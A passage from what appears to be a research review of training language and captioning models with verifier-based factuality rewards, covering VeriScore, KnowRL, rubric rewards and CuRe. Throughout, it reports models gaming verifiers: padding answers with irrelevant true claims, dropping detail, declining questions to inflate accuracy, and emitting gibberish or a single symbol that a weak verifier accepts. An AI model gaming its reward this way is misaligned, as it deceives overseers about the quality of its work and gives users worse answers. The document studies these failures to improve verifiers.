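Human judges confirmed a large gain. The summaries became shorter and reused more of the article's words, but the model did not copy long passages. Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, mostly from rejected to accepted. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as the offence for which two people were arrested, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader. The smallest model they trained, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of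 the reference summaries.

The table also suggests that training removed the errors the classifier could detect and left the others about as common as before. If the classifier accepted every summary that people found supported, it wrongly accepted 37% of all summaries before training and 38% after training with *α* = 0.1. The share it rejected fell from 36% to 5%. These estimates are rough because people judged summaries of only 100 articles. But Roit and colleagues also found that most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as names, numbers and job titles, and that the classifier had accepted most of these.

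By the same estimate, the classifier accepts about 88% of the unsupported summaries that the trained model still writes. Under the formula in the first section, a further real improvement of 10 points would raise the model's score by only about 1 point. A verifier used as the training reward is therefore a poor measure of the errors that remain.

### Long answers rewarded claim by claim

Longer answers give a generator more room to game the verifier. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B using VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims from an answer and compares each with web search results. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

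Their reward has up to three parts. The precision term is *S*/(*T* + 1), and the detail term is a small multiple of ln(1 + *S*). The relevance term adds 0.1 if a language model prefers the answer over one from a reference model. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
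| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail weight 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weight 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The second reward is the best judged by claims alone, with the highest precision and more detail than most. But its answers scored lowest on GPT-4o's preference, and Chen and colleagues found that they contained more general statements with little bearing on the question. The relevance term lowered precision by about 2 points compared with the precision-only reward and raised GPT-4o's preference by 11. Even the precision-only reward didn't make answers shorter, probably because *S*/(*T* + 1) slightly favours longer answers.

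VeriScore's original models produced the final scores, while a different model did the checking during training. Using different models guards against the quirks of one model but not against weaknesses in the method, and no people checked the answers.

### Requiring every claim to be supported

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the main reward only to answers in which every claim was supported. On questions about supplied documents, the share of fully supported answers from one of their 7-billion-parameter models rose from 35.0% to 82.3%. The average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2, and supported claims per answer fell by half, from about 12 to 6.

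Much of the improvement could come from shorter answers. After training, 95.4% of individual claims were supported. At that rate, if errors were independent, an answer with 14 claims would be fully supported about half the time, and one with six about three quarters of the time.

This happened even though the reward already included a penalty for uninformative answers. Wang and colleagues tried two other remedies. When they rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's answers, the number of claims increased little. When they rewarded the number of claims directly, it did increase, but accuracy was the lowest of the methods they compared.

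Another all-or-nothing reward preserved detail much better. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) rewarded an answer unless it contradicted the web pages returned by a search. This training cut the share of wrong claims in their 8-billion-parameter model's long answers by 39.3% and kept the number of correct claims nearly the same. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when they used VeriScore as the reward. Models from a different developer did the final checking, so the gain is less likely to reflect errors peculiar to the training verifier.

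Two differences probably explain why this model lost less detail. Chen and colleagues penalized movement away from the starting model, as Roit and colleagues had, whereas Wang and colleagues removed that penalty. Chen and colleagues also treated neutral claims as acceptable, as the judge prompt in *Frames2LoRA* does, so the model was not penalized for details missing from the search results, whether true or invented.

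### Do the gains hold up?

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reran five published training methods on the same base model. None produced a substantial gain on the tests used for all five. This is weak evidence that the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* fails, because the team ran only about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted far fewer weights.

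In their study, a model trained without the relevance term was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It said that it had no information and then described what garden designers do, which scored 0.93 on the precision term. An answer that only admitted ignorance would have scored 0, and a relevance term worth at most 0.1 can't make up the difference.

Amatya and colleagues conclude that models exploit this, but their short training run doesn't show that training increased the padding. By their counts, true but irrelevant claims fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 per biography after training, and rose from 4.0 to 4.4 on more general questions. The clearest evidence that models learn to pad is that GPT-4o's preference fell when Chen and colleagues trained without the relevance term.

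KnowRL, another of the five methods, shows how declining to answer can inflate a score. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds. In several training runs, but not all, the model ended up declining almost every question. The released model's published accuracy counts only the questions it attempts. On 500 questions, Amatya and colleagues found that this accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

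### Gaming the score or fooling the verifier?

For factuality rewards on text, the evidence suggests that models mainly game the score by padding their answers with true claims. Two of the paper's authors labelled 300 claims from the untrained model and the five trained ones, using the same search results as VeriScore. Where they agreed, 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted were supported. Longer training might still uncover errors that this sample doesn't contain, and Roit and colleagues' results show that errors a verifier misses can survive training.

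Generators do learn to fool weak verifiers on other tasks. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small trained verifier checked answers to mathematics problems. After about 450 training steps, the verifier's reward rose and diverged from GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers. The generator had learned to output either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted both.

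*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this more precisely. The verifiers checked answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria, such as facts that the answer should mention. At regular intervals, the researchers had three stronger models check the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met. They counted an error when all three models judged that the answer did not meet the criterion.

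| Verifier used for the medical reward | Errors among newly met criteria |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |

Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts wrongly marked a criterion as met. An error rate measured on ordinary answers can therefore be a poor guide to the errors that training a generator will expose. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger verifier kept improving. About a third of the errors came from accepting a criterion that the answer only partly met, a problem similar to that of the bundled conditions in an earlier section.

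A stronger verifier didn't prevent gaming. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the criteria mostly rewarded mentioning things and seldom penalized mistakes.

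*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a test that developers can run before training to see whether a verifier scores too generously on average. The test uses generated examples whose true reward is known. During training, one flawed reward stayed near its maximum while the true reward fell. False acceptances are probably more dangerous than false rejections in training, because the generator can learn to produce more outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts.

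### Captions rewarded for matching the picture

Image captioners can game a score in the same way. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) warns that a reward based on the share of invented objects encourages a model to name fewer objects. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) therefore counts missing facts as well as invented ones, using 160 images with human-written captions, to distinguish models that perceive images better from models that just say less.

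*Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017) was an early attempt for video. It used an entailment classifier to correct CIDEr, a score for shared wording. The strongest recent case is *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 30-billion-parameter captioner with a reward called CuRe. To compute this reward, a larger vision-language model splits each caption into claims and checks them against the video. It then matches the supported claims to those in a reference caption by Gemini 3.0 Pro.

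Precision gives full credit to supported claims that match the reference and half credit to supported claims that the reference lacks. Recall measures how much of the reference the caption covers, and also gives limited credit for extra details. Without that limit, the captioner padded its captions with true but redundant details. The final reward weights precision at 0.7 and recall at 0.3, and subtracts a penalty for excessive length.

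All versions below started from the same captioner, which had already been trained on example captions. The first two columns compare events in the caption with those in a reference description. For the last column, a model used only the caption to answer human-checked questions about each video.

| Reward | Event precision | Event recall | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
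| None | 31.4% | 38.8% | 64.5% |
| Precision only | 43.1% | 34.6% | 66.0% |
| Recall only | 36.4% | 39.9% | 65.7% |
| Both (CuRe) | 48.2% | 36.3% | 67.8% |

Training for precision alone made the captions more accurate but less complete. Combining both terms recovered some of the lost recall and gave the best precision. The questions are the more independent check because they don't depend on CuRe's verifier or reference captions. Scores on them also improved, but by 3 points, compared with 17 for precision.

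The results also don't show how many false claims the verifier rewarded. The verifier and the captioner both belong to the Qwen3-VL family, so they may make the same mistakes, as DualFact's captioner and video verifier probably did. Gao and colleagues report no human check of the verifier's judgments. Having people label the claims it accepts before and after training would show whether false acceptances became more common.
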